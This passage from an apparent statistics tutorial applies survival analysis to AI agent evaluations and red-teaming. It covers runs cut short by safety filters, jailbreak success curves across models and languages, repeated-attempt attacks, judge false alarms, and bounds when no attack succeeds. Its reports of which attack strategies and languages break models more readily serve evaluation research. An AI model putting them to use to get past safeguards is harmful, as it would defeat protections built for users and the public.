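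Weighting requires that the log record what the stops depend on and that every kind of run have some chance of continuing. A filter that follows a fixed rule makes it hard to meet both requirements, because the more completely the log records what the filter reacts to, the more clearly the runs divide into those it always stops and those it never stops. Weighting is better suited to stops with an element of chance, such as crashes that are more common when an agent uses a lot of memory.

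If an evaluator abandons every run below a certain score, a written stopping rule isn't enough to correct for the stops, because no comparable runs are left to represent the abandoned ones. Continuing a random one in five of those runs and giving each a weight of 5 would solve the problem and still save most of the money.

### Combining weights with predictions

An evaluator can also use the log to predict whether a stopped run would have succeeded. *Augmented* weighting combines such predictions with IPCW. Let m be the predicted chance of success by step 100, and let Y be 1 for a run that succeeded by then and 0 for one that didn't. Each run contributes

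- m, if it stopped early
- m + (Y − m)/K, if its result is known.

The average of these contributions is the estimated success rate. The second line uses the prediction errors in finished runs, with IPCW weights, to correct the predictions for all runs. In the original example with 100 runs, every run with progress would succeed if nothing stopped it, so the correct m for those runs is 1, and the correct K is 0.5. The table shows what happens when one or both are wrong, with the prediction for runs without progress kept at 0.

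| Predicted success, m | Chance of escaping the filter, K | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.75 (wrong) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 (wrong) | 0.5 (correct) | 0.50 |
| 0.8 (wrong) | 0.75 (wrong) | 0.47 |

*Doubly Robust Inference for Targeted Minimum Loss Based Estimation in Randomized Trials* (Díaz and van der Laan, 2017) calls an estimator of this kind *doubly robust* because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either of its two models is correct. In simulated trials with dropout, *An Efficient Doubly-robust Imputation Framework for Longitudinal Dropout* (2023) found acceptable bias when one model was wrong and worse results when both were wrong.

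If the filter reacts to something the log didn't record, the predictions and the weights are probably both wrong, so double robustness doesn't protect the estimate. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation for patients who drop out because of unmeasured health problems.

The method is more reliable when evaluators choose the chance of continuing each run themselves, as Lotan and colleagues do for their bounds on the number of interactions. Because K is known, their correction is unbiased even when the predictions are poor, and better predictions only reduce the random error. Their full method, which also adjusts how it allocates the budget, stayed closer to its 90% target than plain weighting, which gave bounds that were higher than necessary.

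### Filling in the stopped runs

*Multiple imputation* repeatedly fills in the missing results with random draws. For the ten invented runs, the evaluator could use the chances of success that Kaplan–Meier implies for runs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which are 0.53, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.33. In one draw, run 2 might succeed and the other three fail, which gives a success rate of 5/10. Over many draws, the average is again 0.58.

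Repeating the draws shows how much uncertainty the missing results add. The evaluator adds the variance between completed data sets to the ordinary variance within them. For the ten runs, this gives a standard error of about 0.18, compared with 0.21 from Greenwood's formula. The 0.18 is too small because every draw uses the same four chances, which are uncertain because they come from only a few runs. A better procedure resamples the ten runs and re-estimates the chances before each draw.

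Like weighting, imputation improves on Kaplan–Meier only if it uses information that Kaplan–Meier does not. In the example with 100 runs, all 25 runs that had made progress and were not stopped succeeded. Treating the 25 stopped runs as successes too gives the correct estimate of 0.50.

Imputation is risky when the filter stops every run of some kind, because it still produces an estimate by extrapolating from other kinds of run, and an evaluator can't tell this from the result. With weighting, the evaluator can see that the weights are enormous or that no comparable runs are left.

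### Bounds that need no assumption about the stops

The range of 0.40 to 0.80 for the ten runs needs no assumption about the four stopped runs. *Bounds for a joint distribution function with fixed sub-distribution functions* (Peterson, 1976) derives such bounds for competing risks and shows that they are sharp, meaning the data alone cannot narrow them.

The range can be much narrower at a short budget. Only run 2 had stopped by 20 steps, so the range there is 0.20 to 0.30. An evaluator may therefore be able to report a result at a short budget without assuming anything about the stops, even when the result at the full cap depends heavily on such an assumption.

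The bounds don't account for chance variation between runs. The exact 95% interval for 4 successes in 10 starts at 0.12, and the interval for 8 in 10 ends at 0.97. The range from 0.12 to 0.97 allows for both chance and the unknown outcomes of the stopped runs, but we learn almost nothing about the agent from it. With 1,000 runs and 20 early stops, the bounds would be 2 percentage points apart, and most comparisons between agents would come out the same under any assumption about the stops.

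Weak assumptions can narrow the range. If the crashes are independent, the success rate without safety stops lies between 0.4825 and 0.73, as the competing-risks analysis showed. If the filter also tends to stop promising runs, the two safety-stopped runs were at least as likely to succeed as Kaplan–Meier assumes, and the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.73. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate of a dangerous capability should then treat 0.58 as a minimum.

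### Sensitivity analysis

A *sensitivity analysis* varies the assumption and reports how the result changes. One simple version multiplies the chances that Kaplan–Meier gives the stopped runs by a factor k. For the ten runs, these chances add up to 1.8, so

F(100) = (4 + 1.8k) / 10

| k | Expected successes among the four stopped runs | F(100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
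| 1 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.67 |

The evaluator can also solve for the value of k at which a conclusion changes. For the claim that the agent succeeds in more than half of its runs, setting F(100) to 0.5 gives k = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. The claim is false if the stopped runs had less than 56% of the chance of success that Kaplan–Meier assigns them. If a second agent had no interruptions and a success rate of 0.65, the first agent would have a higher success rate only if k were above 1.39.

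Whether a factor of 0.56 is believable depends on what stopped the runs. It would be quite plausible if the agent was repeating a failed command before each stop, but surprising if a power cut ended the runs. With only ten runs, the 95% interval extends from 0.25 to 0.93, so chance alone leaves the claim unsettled. With more runs, it makes sense to find the k at which the lower end of the interval, rather than the estimate itself, drops below 0.5.

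The calculation for Claude Opus 5.5 on Accelerate Bench was of this type. To match Claude Sonnet 5.5, it would have needed to score about 1.3 times as high on its three stopped tasks as it averaged on the other 29, which is possible but not an obvious guess.

Different kinds of stop may need different factors. If the crashes are independent and only the two safety stops are in doubt, the formula becomes

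F(100) = 0.4825 + 0.0975k

Varying k from 0.5 to 1.5 now gives 0.53 to 0.63, about half the width of the range in the table.

The factor k has an awkward upper limit, because a chance can't exceed 1. Run 2 would reach that limit at k = 1.875. Slud and Rubinstein avoid this by varying ρ, the hazard of the stopped runs relative to the others. They track the stopped runs as a separate group. When one of r at-risk runs succeeds, each stopped run that has not yet succeeded gets through that step without success with probability

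(r − 1) / (r − 1 + ρ)

At step 60, for example, r is 3, so the chance that run 7 would have succeeded there is 1/3 if ρ = 1 and 1/2 if ρ = 2. Applying this to all four stopped runs gives a success rate of 0.51 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.66 for ρ = 2. The estimate is 0.40 when ρ = 0 and approaches 0.80 as ρ grows, so the method covers the whole range between the bounds.

Among the 167 men with prostate cancer in Slud and Rubinstein's example, estimated survival at 51 months was 0.31, and Peterson's bounds were 0.17 and 0.43. Assuming only that ρ lies between 0.5 and 2 narrowed the bounds to 0.26 and 0.36. That range for ρ is arbitrary, though. Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the recorded characteristics of the people who were lost with those of the people who remained, and using the differences to judge how far ρ could be from 1. For agents, transcripts of the stopped runs provide more detailed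 evidence of this kind.

An evaluator can use both weighting and sensitivity analysis. *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) presents a method that adjusts for the recorded causes of stopping and then shows how sensitive the result is to unrecorded causes.

### Resuming a random sample of stopped runs

The strongest remedy is to find out what happens to some of the stopped runs. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. HIV clinics in Africa have used it because they lose contact with many patients, some of whom have died.

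*Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* (Yiannoutsos, An and colleagues, 2008) studied 8,977 adults at two clinics in Kenya, of whom 3,624 had dropped out. Outreach workers looked for 1,143 of the dropouts and learned whether 621 of them were alive or dead. The clinics' records gave a first-year death rate of 1.7%. Adding the deaths the outreach workers discovered raised it to 2.8%. Weighting the traced patients to represent all the dropouts raised it to 9.2% or 9.9%, depending on the method.

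Most of the correction came from the weights, because each of the 621 traced patients represented about six dropouts. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* reports a similar change in Zambia, where clinics tried to trace about 10% of 28,111 lost patients. Estimated mortality after two years rose from 1.9% to 7.0%.

For agents, suppose an evaluator picks 10 of the 25 filtered runs in the example at random and resumes them in a sandbox with the filter off. All 10 succeed at step 50. Each represents 2.5 stopped runs, so it has a weight of 2.5 from step 40 onwards. At step 50, the weighted at-risk set is 75 + 25 = 100 runs, of which 25 + 25 = 50 succeed, so the estimate is the correct 0.50. Adding the 10 results without weights would give 35 successes among 85 runs at risk, or 0.41, because it would still treat the other 15 stopped runs as independently censored.

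This requires no log and no assumption about why the filter stopped the runs, but following up only a sample adds some random error. If half of the 25 stopped runs would have succeeded, following up ten of the 25 would add a standard error of about 3 percentage points to the overall success rate. Without follow-up, the bounds on that rate are 25 points apart.

The sample has to be random, and it is best to draw it before anyone reads the transcripts, because an evaluator who has read them may prefer the runs that look interesting. *Comparison of Methods to Correct Survival Estimates and Survival Regression Analysis*, a study in Malawi, likewise concludes that choosing the sampling frame in advance requires fewer assumptions than adjusting afterwards.

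Random selection doesn't have to give every stopped run the same chance of being resumed. *Deductive semiparametric estimation in Double-Sampling Designs with application to PEPFAR* (2019) recommends concentrating on dropouts whose histories make them especially informative or easy to reach. An evaluator might resume a random 8 of 10 safety stops but only 5 of 50 crashes, and weight the resumed runs by 1.25 and 10 respectively. Resuming only recent stops because the older containers no longer exist would be riskier, since the recent runs can't represent the older ones if the agent or its tasks have changed.

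Follow-up can also fail. In Kenya, the outreach workers found only 54% of the patients they looked for, and the patients they missed may have been more likely to have died. For agents, the same problem arises if some saved states are damaged or if the filter is still on and stops a resumed run again. An evaluator should report these cases as still unknown and calculate bounds for them.

### When a resumed run differs from an uninterrupted one

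Double sampling assumes that the resumed run ends as it would have ended without the interruption. Several things can break this assumption:

- **Lost state.** A copy of the agent's files doesn't include programs that were running, open network connections or data in memory. An agent may have to restart a server or repeat an hour of computation.
- **A different conversation.** If the harness replaces a long history with a summary, the agent may lose a detail it needed. An error message or a refusal left in the history can also change what the agent does next.
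- **A different limit.** A resumed run should get only the steps that remained, unlike the continuations in Accelerate Bench.
- **Different conditions.** If a run crashed for lack of memory, resuming it with more memory measures success under a looser limit. The provider may also have updated the model in the meantime.

Evaluators can test for such differences by deliberately interrupting some healthy runs and resuming them. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) proposes a similar check for medical records, in which researchers also contact some patients whose data are complete and compare the new answers with the old ones. For agents, evaluators would choose the healthy runs at random and compare their success rate with that of the runs left alone. With 50 runs in each group and a success rate near 50%, the difference has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the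 test would reliably detect only a large difference.

Lotan and colleagues suggest resuming runs in practice too. When employees stop runs before the agent has finished the task, the company could continue a random share of them in a sandbox. Their experiments start every task from scratch, so they don't test whether this works.

### Why a new run is not a substitute

If the saved state is gone, restarting the task with the filter off can still bias the success rate, because a new run has the same chance of success as any run at step 0, while the stopped run may already have been close to success. In the example, half of all runs are promising, but all 25 of the stopped runs were. Replacing them with new, unfiltered runs would add an average of 12.5 successes to the 25 already observed, which gives a success rate of 0.375 instead of 0.50.

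Leaving the filter on and rerunning until a result appears is worse. The filter stops half of the promising runs and none of the others, so the success rate among scored runs would be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.50), or 0.33, which is no better than the Kaplan–Meier estimate without the log.

Reruns can also change which kinds of success end up in the data. If the filter blocks exploit code, the successful runs that finish may be those in which the agent found a password in a file and didn't need an exploit. The evaluator would then have a result for every task but little evidence of whether the agent can write exploits.

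New runs are useful if the evaluator treats them as a separate sample. The evaluator draws tasks at random from the whole benchmark, not just from those where the filter stopped a run, and runs each task once with the filter off. In the example, such a sample would on average give the correct 0.50 without using the interrupted runs.

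## Red-team runs and the time to the first successful attack

Red-teamers attack an AI system to find out whether they can make it do something harmful. They rarely stop after one refusal, because a language model's answers vary, and a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. A run is the series of attempts on one harmful request, and the event is the first attempt that succeeds. Time is measured in attempts, conversation turns or attack strategies. S(t) is the share of requests on which no attack has succeeded through attempt t, so the developer wants it to stay high.

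### Ten identical attempts on three small models

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) tested Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on 60 requests. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with 20 from each of three categories. Each model received each request up to ten times in the same words, each time in a new conversation. A larger model judged the answers, and a run ended at the first one it classified as harmful compliance.

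| Model | Success by attempt 5 | Success by attempt 10 | Median listed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.43 | 0.52 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 6 |

All runs have the same cap and none stops early, so the Kaplan–Meier estimates at attempt 10 are simple proportions of the requests: 31/60, 6/60 and 4/60.

The log-rank test clearly separates Phi-3 Mini from the other two models. Its statistic is 24.9 against Llama and 31.2 against Qwen, where anything above 3.84 is significant. Between Llama and Qwen the statistic is only 0.49 (p = 0.48), but that doesn't show that the two are equally robust. So few attacks succeeded that the exact 95% intervals for the success rates are wide, at about 4% to 21% for Llama and 2% to 16% for Qwen.

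Topol ran nine more tests to compare the models within each category. On the requests labelled "general harm", attacks succeeded on 4 of 20 with Llama and none with Qwen. The log-rank test gives p = 0.037, and Topol concludes that Qwen is more resilient in this category. This is weak evidence because it comes from one of nine tests, and Fisher's exact test, which compares the same counts without the timing, gives p ≈ 0.11.

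### Misleading medians and falling hazards

Llama's listed median of 2 attempts can't be a survival median, because Llama still had 90% survival at attempt 10. The paper's figure appears to cover only the runs in which an attack succeeded. Phi-3 Mini also has a listed median of 2, but attacks had still not succeeded on 57% of requests after five attempts and 48% after ten, so its survival median lies between attempts 6 and 10. Readers who compare the listed medians would think attacks succeed equally quickly against both models, although they succeeded five times as often against Phi-3 Mini.

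Phi-3 Mini's hazard falls during the runs. Attacks succeeded on 26 of the 60 requests in the first five attempts and on only 5 of the remaining 34 in the next five. Every attempt started with a fresh context, so the model had no record of earlier attempts, and the chance of success on a given request should have been the same at attempt 10 as at attempt 1. This conflicts with Topol's interpretation of the early peak as a window in which the model's guardrails weaken. Topol also suggests that resetting the context during this window could help, but the context was already reset for every attempt.

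A mixture of easy and hard requests explains the fall, as it did for mixed tasks. At the start, 20 of the 60 requests were about misinformation, the category in which Phi-3 Mini complied most readily. After five attempts, 15 of those 20 had succeeded, so only 5 of the 34 requests still at risk were about misinformation.

If each request has a fixed chance of success per attempt, the pooled hazard can only stay level or fall on average. Any rise in the curves for Llama and Qwen, which are based on six and four successes respectively, is therefore probably due to chance. Supporting Topol's advice to consider the shape of the hazard when choosing a model for long-running applications would require a different experiment, with all attempts in the same conversation.

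Topol calls the censoring "informative" in the everyday sense, because resisting all ten attempts is evidence of a model's robustness. In the statistical sense, the censoring is independent, since every unsuccessful run ends at attempt 10 whatever happened in it. The paper assumes this independence in its list of limitations.

### Discovery curves for agents with tools

Talokar and colleagues measure time in strategies. Each strategy is a plan for a conversation of up to ten turns, which an attacking model carries out while adapting to the agent's replies. A run ends when a strategy completes every phase of its plan, or after ten strategies without success. They call the success curve F(s) a discovery curve and summarise it with the *restricted mean jailbreak discovery* (RMJD), where a jailbreak is a successful attack:

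RMJD = F(1) + F(2) + … + F(10)

RMJD is the average score across requests. A request scores 10 if strategy 1 succeeds on it, 1 if only strategy 10 succeeds, and 0 if all ten fail. If strategy 1 succeeds on half of the requests and every strategy fails on the rest, RMJD is 5. If only strategy 10 succeeds on that half, RMJD is 0.5, although the success rate is 50% in both cases.

Different final success rates can also give the same RMJD. Success on a quarter of requests at strategy 1 and success on half of them at strategy 6 both give 2.5. So RMJD needs to be reported with the final success rate, just as the restricted mean does. The two together also give the average number of strategies tried per request, which is 10 + F(10) − RMJD.

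In English, attacks succeeded on 85% of requests against Qwen3-Next, about 68% against DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% against Gemini 3 Flash, 44% against GPT-5.1 and about 29% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five models rank in the same order by RMJD, and the order hardly depends on the number of strategies. The curves add information about how much effort an attacker needs.

The ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on GPT-4.1-mini. The method with the lower success rate at one attempt had the higher rate by attempt 15. A benchmark that allows one attempt per request would therefore have ranked the wrong method as the greater threat to a model that faces persistent attackers.

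A falling hazard is harder to interpret for strategies than for Topol's identical attempts. The hazard may fall because the data mix easier and harder requests, or because the language model that writes the strategies, ten at a time, lists its best ideas first. Shuffling the strategies for each request would remove the second explanation. The choice of time unit also matters, because a failed strategy can use all ten turns while a successful one may need only three or four.

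### Comparing languages within each request

Talokar and colleagues ran the same strategies in seven languages with three of the models. To estimate the effect of language, they used a Cox model *stratified* by request:

h_i(s) = h₀ᵢ(s) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each request i has its own baseline hazard h₀ᵢ, and the features x encode the language. The model compares an English run only with runs of the same request in other languages, so differences in difficulty between requests can't be mistaken for differences between languages. The same approach would suit Topol's data, where all three AI models received the same 60 requests but the log-rank test treats their runs as unrelated groups.

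Hazard ratios above 1 mean that attacks succeed more readily than in English. These are the five comparisons whose 95% interval excludes 1:

| Model | Language | Hazard ratio, 95% interval | Success rate | Success rate in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 | 80% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 1.04 to 1.64 | 64% | 60% |
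| Gemini 3 Flash | Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 | 66% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 | 69% | 60% |

The other 13 intervals, including all six for GPT-5.1, contain 1. With 18 intervals, about one would exclude 1 by chance. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, only the intervals for Telugu for Qwen3-Next and Urdu for Gemini 3 Flash still exclude 1.

Telugu shows what survival analysis adds to a success rate. After ten strategies, the success rate with Qwen3-Next is only 5 points lower than in English, but the hazard per strategy is more than 40% lower at the middle of the interval. Presumably most of the Telugu attacks also succeeded but needed more strategies. Part of the difference between these two results is technical, because hazard ratios within requests tend to lie further from 1 than ratios in pooled data.

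A lower hazard can reflect poor ability as well as caution. In the Hindi and Telugu conversations, Talokar and colleagues found that Qwen3-Next often used its tools badly, so its output didn't achieve the attacker's goal. The hazard ratio therefore depends on both the model's willingness to comply and its ability to do so. Estimating separate hazards for refusals and for failed attempts to comply would help distinguish the two.

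They also count a request as broken if an attack succeeds in any of the seven languages. By this count, the success rate for GPT-5.1 is 77%, compared with 44% to 53% in a single language. They take this as a measure of the risk from switching languages, but it also gives the attacker seven runs per request instead of one. Seven runs in English might also have raised the rate, and comparing the two would show how much of the increase comes from language.

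### When no attack succeeds

A red team may try hundreds of attacks without a single success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for n above 30. For ten attempts, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. The limit of 31% quoted earlier for ten runs is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 5%.

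*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to published sets of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. A model that answers one prompt in 1,000 harmfully would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts, and about a 12% chance with 2,100. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance below 5%.

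The 3/n bound remains valid even if testers decide when to stop as they go along, provided that no attack has succeeded yet. It falls below the true p only after more than 3/p attempts without a success, and the chance of that many failures in a row is at most 5%.

### One prompt many times or many prompts once

With 300 attempts and no success, the bound is 1%, but 1% of what depends on how the testers spent the attempts.

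If the red team made all 300 attempts on one prompt, that prompt has at most a 1% chance of success per attempt, but the result doesn't apply to other prompts. If they made one attempt on each of 300 randomly chosen prompts, the average chance of success on a first attempt is at most 1% for prompts of that kind. This average doesn't determine how often an attacker would succeed with repeated attempts. An average of 0.9% could mean that every prompt has a 0.9% chance per attempt, or that 0.9% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on each prompt would succeed on about 60% of prompts in the first case and 0.9% in the second.

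Topol's test of Qwen on general harm combines the two designs, with ten attempts on each of 20 prompts. None succeeded, and Topol calls the model "completely resistant" in this category. Treating the 200 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate per attempt, but this assumes that all prompts are equally hard. The sample contains only 20 prompts, so attacks could still succeed within ten attempts on up to 14% of similar prompts.

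AI developers' own reports of zero successes vary just as much in what they count. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a zero reported by OpenAI comes from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while the attempts in a Gemini report range from 5 to 30 depending on the task. None of these numbers can be used directly as n, the number of independent trials, in the 3/n rule. A 0% reported without a denominator may also have been rounded down from a nonzero rate.

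To predict what persistent attackers can do, Feng and colleagues model the variation between prompts. They assume that each prompt has a fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The pooled hazard at attempt N is then α/(α + β + N − 1), which keeps falling although no prompt's own hazard changes. For large numbers of attempts, survival falls as a power of N, which leads to a simple rule for extrapolating from n attempts to N:

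S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α

If α is 0.4 and half of the prompts have survived 100 attempts, about 20% should survive 1,000, because 0.1^0.4 is about 0.40. In their tests, predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (Their introduction gives 1.25 points instead of 1.66.)

Under the beta distribution, no prompt has a success probability of exactly zero, so the model predicts that every attack eventually succeeds. If some prompts can never succeed, predictions far beyond the data will be too high, as with a Weibull model that leaves out the runs on impossible tasks. The method also can't estimate α from a test in which every attack failed.

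The time to the first success suits cases where an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead measures consistency, counting a prompt as broken only if all k attempts on it succeed. A prompt with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but even after it succeeds, its chance on the next attempt is still only 5%.

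### How judge errors accumulate

Most red-team studies use a language model as the judge of which answers are harmful. When a run ends at the first answer the judge flags, each extra attempt is another chance to flag a harmless one, so a run with a larger attempt budget is more likely to end in a false alarm.

Suppose 20 of 100 prompts have a 20% chance of success per attempt and the other 80 can never succeed. The judge flags every real success but also 1% of harmless answers.

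| Attempts per prompt | True success rate | Success rate according to the judge | First flags that are real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% | 68% |
| 100 | 20% | 71% | 27% |

The true curve levels off at 20%, while the judge's curve keeps rising towards 100%. An analyst who saw only the judge's verdicts would conclude that repeated attempts eventually succeed on nearly every prompt. Missed successes distort the curve less than false alarms do, because a later success on the same prompt is usually detected. If the judge missed a tenth of real successes and raised no false alarms, the measured success rate by attempt 10 would fall by less than one percentage point.

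Topol's judge disagreed with human labels on 17.1% of 749 test cases. This figure includes both misses and false alarms, and false alarms must have been much rarer in the experiment itself, since the judge flagged only 4 of nearly 600 answers by Qwen. But a false-alarm rate of just 1% would flag 9.6% of prompts within ten attempts, almost exactly the success rate for Llama. The evidence that attacks on Llama and Qwen ever succeeded consists of ten flagged answers, which a person could check quickly.

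*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human review of 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% as harmful, but it also reports fewer answers at higher human harm ratings, which fits 22%. The sample included an attack method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

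That correction works only for the budget at which the researchers measured the share. In the invented example, the share falls from 81% to 27% as the number of attempts rises from 1 to 100.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, five flags contain at least one real success 71% of the time. Errors probably cluster on certain prompts, so the true figure is likely to be lower. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this. The study kept all the answers to each prompt and had people check 400 flagged ones. It found that false alarms often affected repeated sampling less than a single attempt, because most successful runs contained several harmful answers, which a run that stops at the first flag would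 not collect.

The judges used by Talokar and colleagues matched human labels much better. Of the phases that the phase-completion judge marked as complete, 99% were complete, and it found 94% of all completed phases. An attack must complete every phase of its plan to succeed, so a single false positive usually can't make a complete refusal count as a success, though it can make a nearly successful attack count as one.

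When a reviewer overturns a flagged success, the run becomes right-censored at that attempt, since nobody knows whether later attempts would have succeeded. Suppose the ten invented runs are attacks and a reviewer rejects the success of run 1 at step 12. Censoring the run there gives F(100) = 1 − 7/8 × 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.53. Counting it as a failure over all 100 steps gives 0.44, but this assumes the model would have resisted for another 88 steps that nobody observed. Censoring may still bias the estimate, because the prompts that produce ambiguous answers may also be the ones on which attacks are most likely to succeed.

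### Attackers who learn or give up

The 3/n rule assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may fail 300 times, discover a weakness and succeed at every attempt from then on. The first 300 failures are therefore little help in predicting attempt 301, and even less help in predicting how a different attacker would do. A success curve applies to a particular pairing of attacker and model. When Talokar and colleagues used weaker models to carry out and judge the attacks, the average score for harmful task completion stayed at about 70%, but it fell to 59% when they also used a weaker model to write the strategies.

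*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on a related quantity, the total probability of the kinds of failure that testers haven't seen yet. The bound is designed to hold no matter when testing stops. Testers have to continue past the first failure to use it, so data from runs that stop at the first successful attack are of limited help. The paper's simulations draw sessions at random from a fixed population, which an adaptive attacker would not do.

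Time is hard to measure when the attackers are human. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which tested a defence against attacks on language models, had to estimate how many hours people had spent. It divided time into equal intervals and counted a person as active in any interval with at least one query. It chose the interval length that gave the closest match to the hours participants reported in a survey, but acknowledged that people may overstate their hours. If the estimated hours are 20% too high, the estimated hazard per hour is about 17% too low, and the system looks harder to break than it is.

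Some red-teamers also leave before recording a successful attack. Those who are getting nowhere are probably more likely to give up, in which case treating them as independently censored makes the estimated success rate too high. Someone who finds a weakness and keeps it secret looks the same in the data as someone who gave up, which makes the estimate too low. Asking people why they stopped would help with those who gave up, but probably not with those who hid a success.

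### Accounts blocked during a run

Providers sometimes suspend accounts that send harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only open models, partly because suspensions were so frequent that interrupted runs might have biased the sample.

As with safety stops, an account suspension is a competing event in a study of what an attacker can achieve against the whole service, provided the attacker can't open another account. In a study of how well the model itself resists attack, the suspension is censoring. That censoring is probably informative, because the provider reacts to what the attacker sends and perhaps to what the model answers.

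A suspension can end every run on the account and prevent others from starting, whereas a filter stops only one run. A team that works through its prompts by category would lose the last categories, and Kaplan–Meier can't correct for prompts that never entered the at-risk set. If the prompts are in random order, those run before the suspension are closer to a fair sample. Spreading each category over several accounts also helps, if the provider has agreed to the test.

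## Setting run limits and reporting the results

A red team can choose how many attempts to make on each prompt, though not when a provider suspends its account. If evaluators set a run's cap using only what they know beforehand, plus perhaps a random draw that they record, the cap can't depend on how the run goes. Censoring at the cap is then independent by design, at least among runs of the same task. If random draws set the caps, the evaluators also know the weights for IPCW exactly.

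Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate F(100) but is limited to an average of 60 steps per run. Capping every run at 60 steps would give no information about steps 61 to 100. The evaluator could instead stop most runs at step 40 and let a random third continue to step 100. The average run length is then at most 40 + 60/3 = 60 steps, and each success after step 40 counts as three. The estimate has more random error than if every run could continue to step 100, because the evaluator sees only about a third of the late successes.

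A fixed rule, such as a limit of 40 steps for hard tasks and 100 for easy ones, also makes censoring independent within each type of task. But then no run on a hard task goes past step 40, so weighting can't estimate what would have happened after that.

### A lower bound on the time to the first unsafe answer

Davidov and colleagues use random caps to predict T, the number of answers a language model will give to a prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. For each new prompt, they want to calculate a lower bound L without generating any answers, such that T is at least L for 90% of prompts. A low bound would mark a prompt that needs stronger safety checks.

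They first train a model on separate prompts. For a prompt x and a probability τ, it predicts q_τ(x), the number of answers within which an unsafe one will appear with probability τ. If the predictions were perfect, q at τ = 0.10 would be the right bound. Because they aren't, the researchers adjust τ using another n prompts:

1. For each prompt, calculate a limit f, which is the predicted q at a fairly high τ, such as 0.20, or a fixed maximum M if that is lower.
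2. With probability π, generate up to f answers and stop at the first unsafe one. Otherwise, generate none.
3. For each candidate τ up to the level from step 1, estimate how often an unsafe answer comes before the candidate bound. To do this, add up 1/π for every prompt where this happened and divide by n.
4. Choose the largest τ for which this share is at most 10%, both at that τ and at every smaller one. The bound for a new prompt is then q_τ(x), or M if that is lower.

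The probabilities π must keep the expected number of answers within a total budget B. Large weights add random error, so Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that minimize the average weight, 1/π. This makes π proportional to 1/√f, up to a maximum of 1. For two prompts with limits of 100 and 400 and a budget of 240 answers, π is 0.8 and 0.4, and the average weight is 1.88. Giving both prompts the same probability, 0.48, would raise the average weight to 2.08.

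A simpler design draws each cap at random without looking at the prompt. If the caps follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 100 answers, only 1.8% of prompts would reach 400 answers, and each would have a weight of 55. With the same budget and a limit of 400 for every prompt, the all-or-nothing design would reach the limit for 25% of prompts, each with a weight of 4.

### Why the caps can't react to the answers

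The weights are correct only if the evaluator commits to each cap before seeing any answers. Suppose 40 of 100 similar prompts would produce an unsafe answer on the eighth attempt and the other 60 never would. The evaluator has enough compute to continue only 50 of them past the fifth attempt. If the evaluator picks those 50 at random, about 20 produce an unsafe answer, and counting each one twice gives an estimate of about 40%, which matches the true rate.

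Suppose the evaluator instead reads the first five answers and continues the 50 prompts that look most worrying, which include all 40. Counting each unsafe answer twice then gives 80%. The weight of 2 is wrong because the evaluator was certain to continue these 40 prompts. Stopping at the first unsafe answer doesn't cause this problem, because T is then known.

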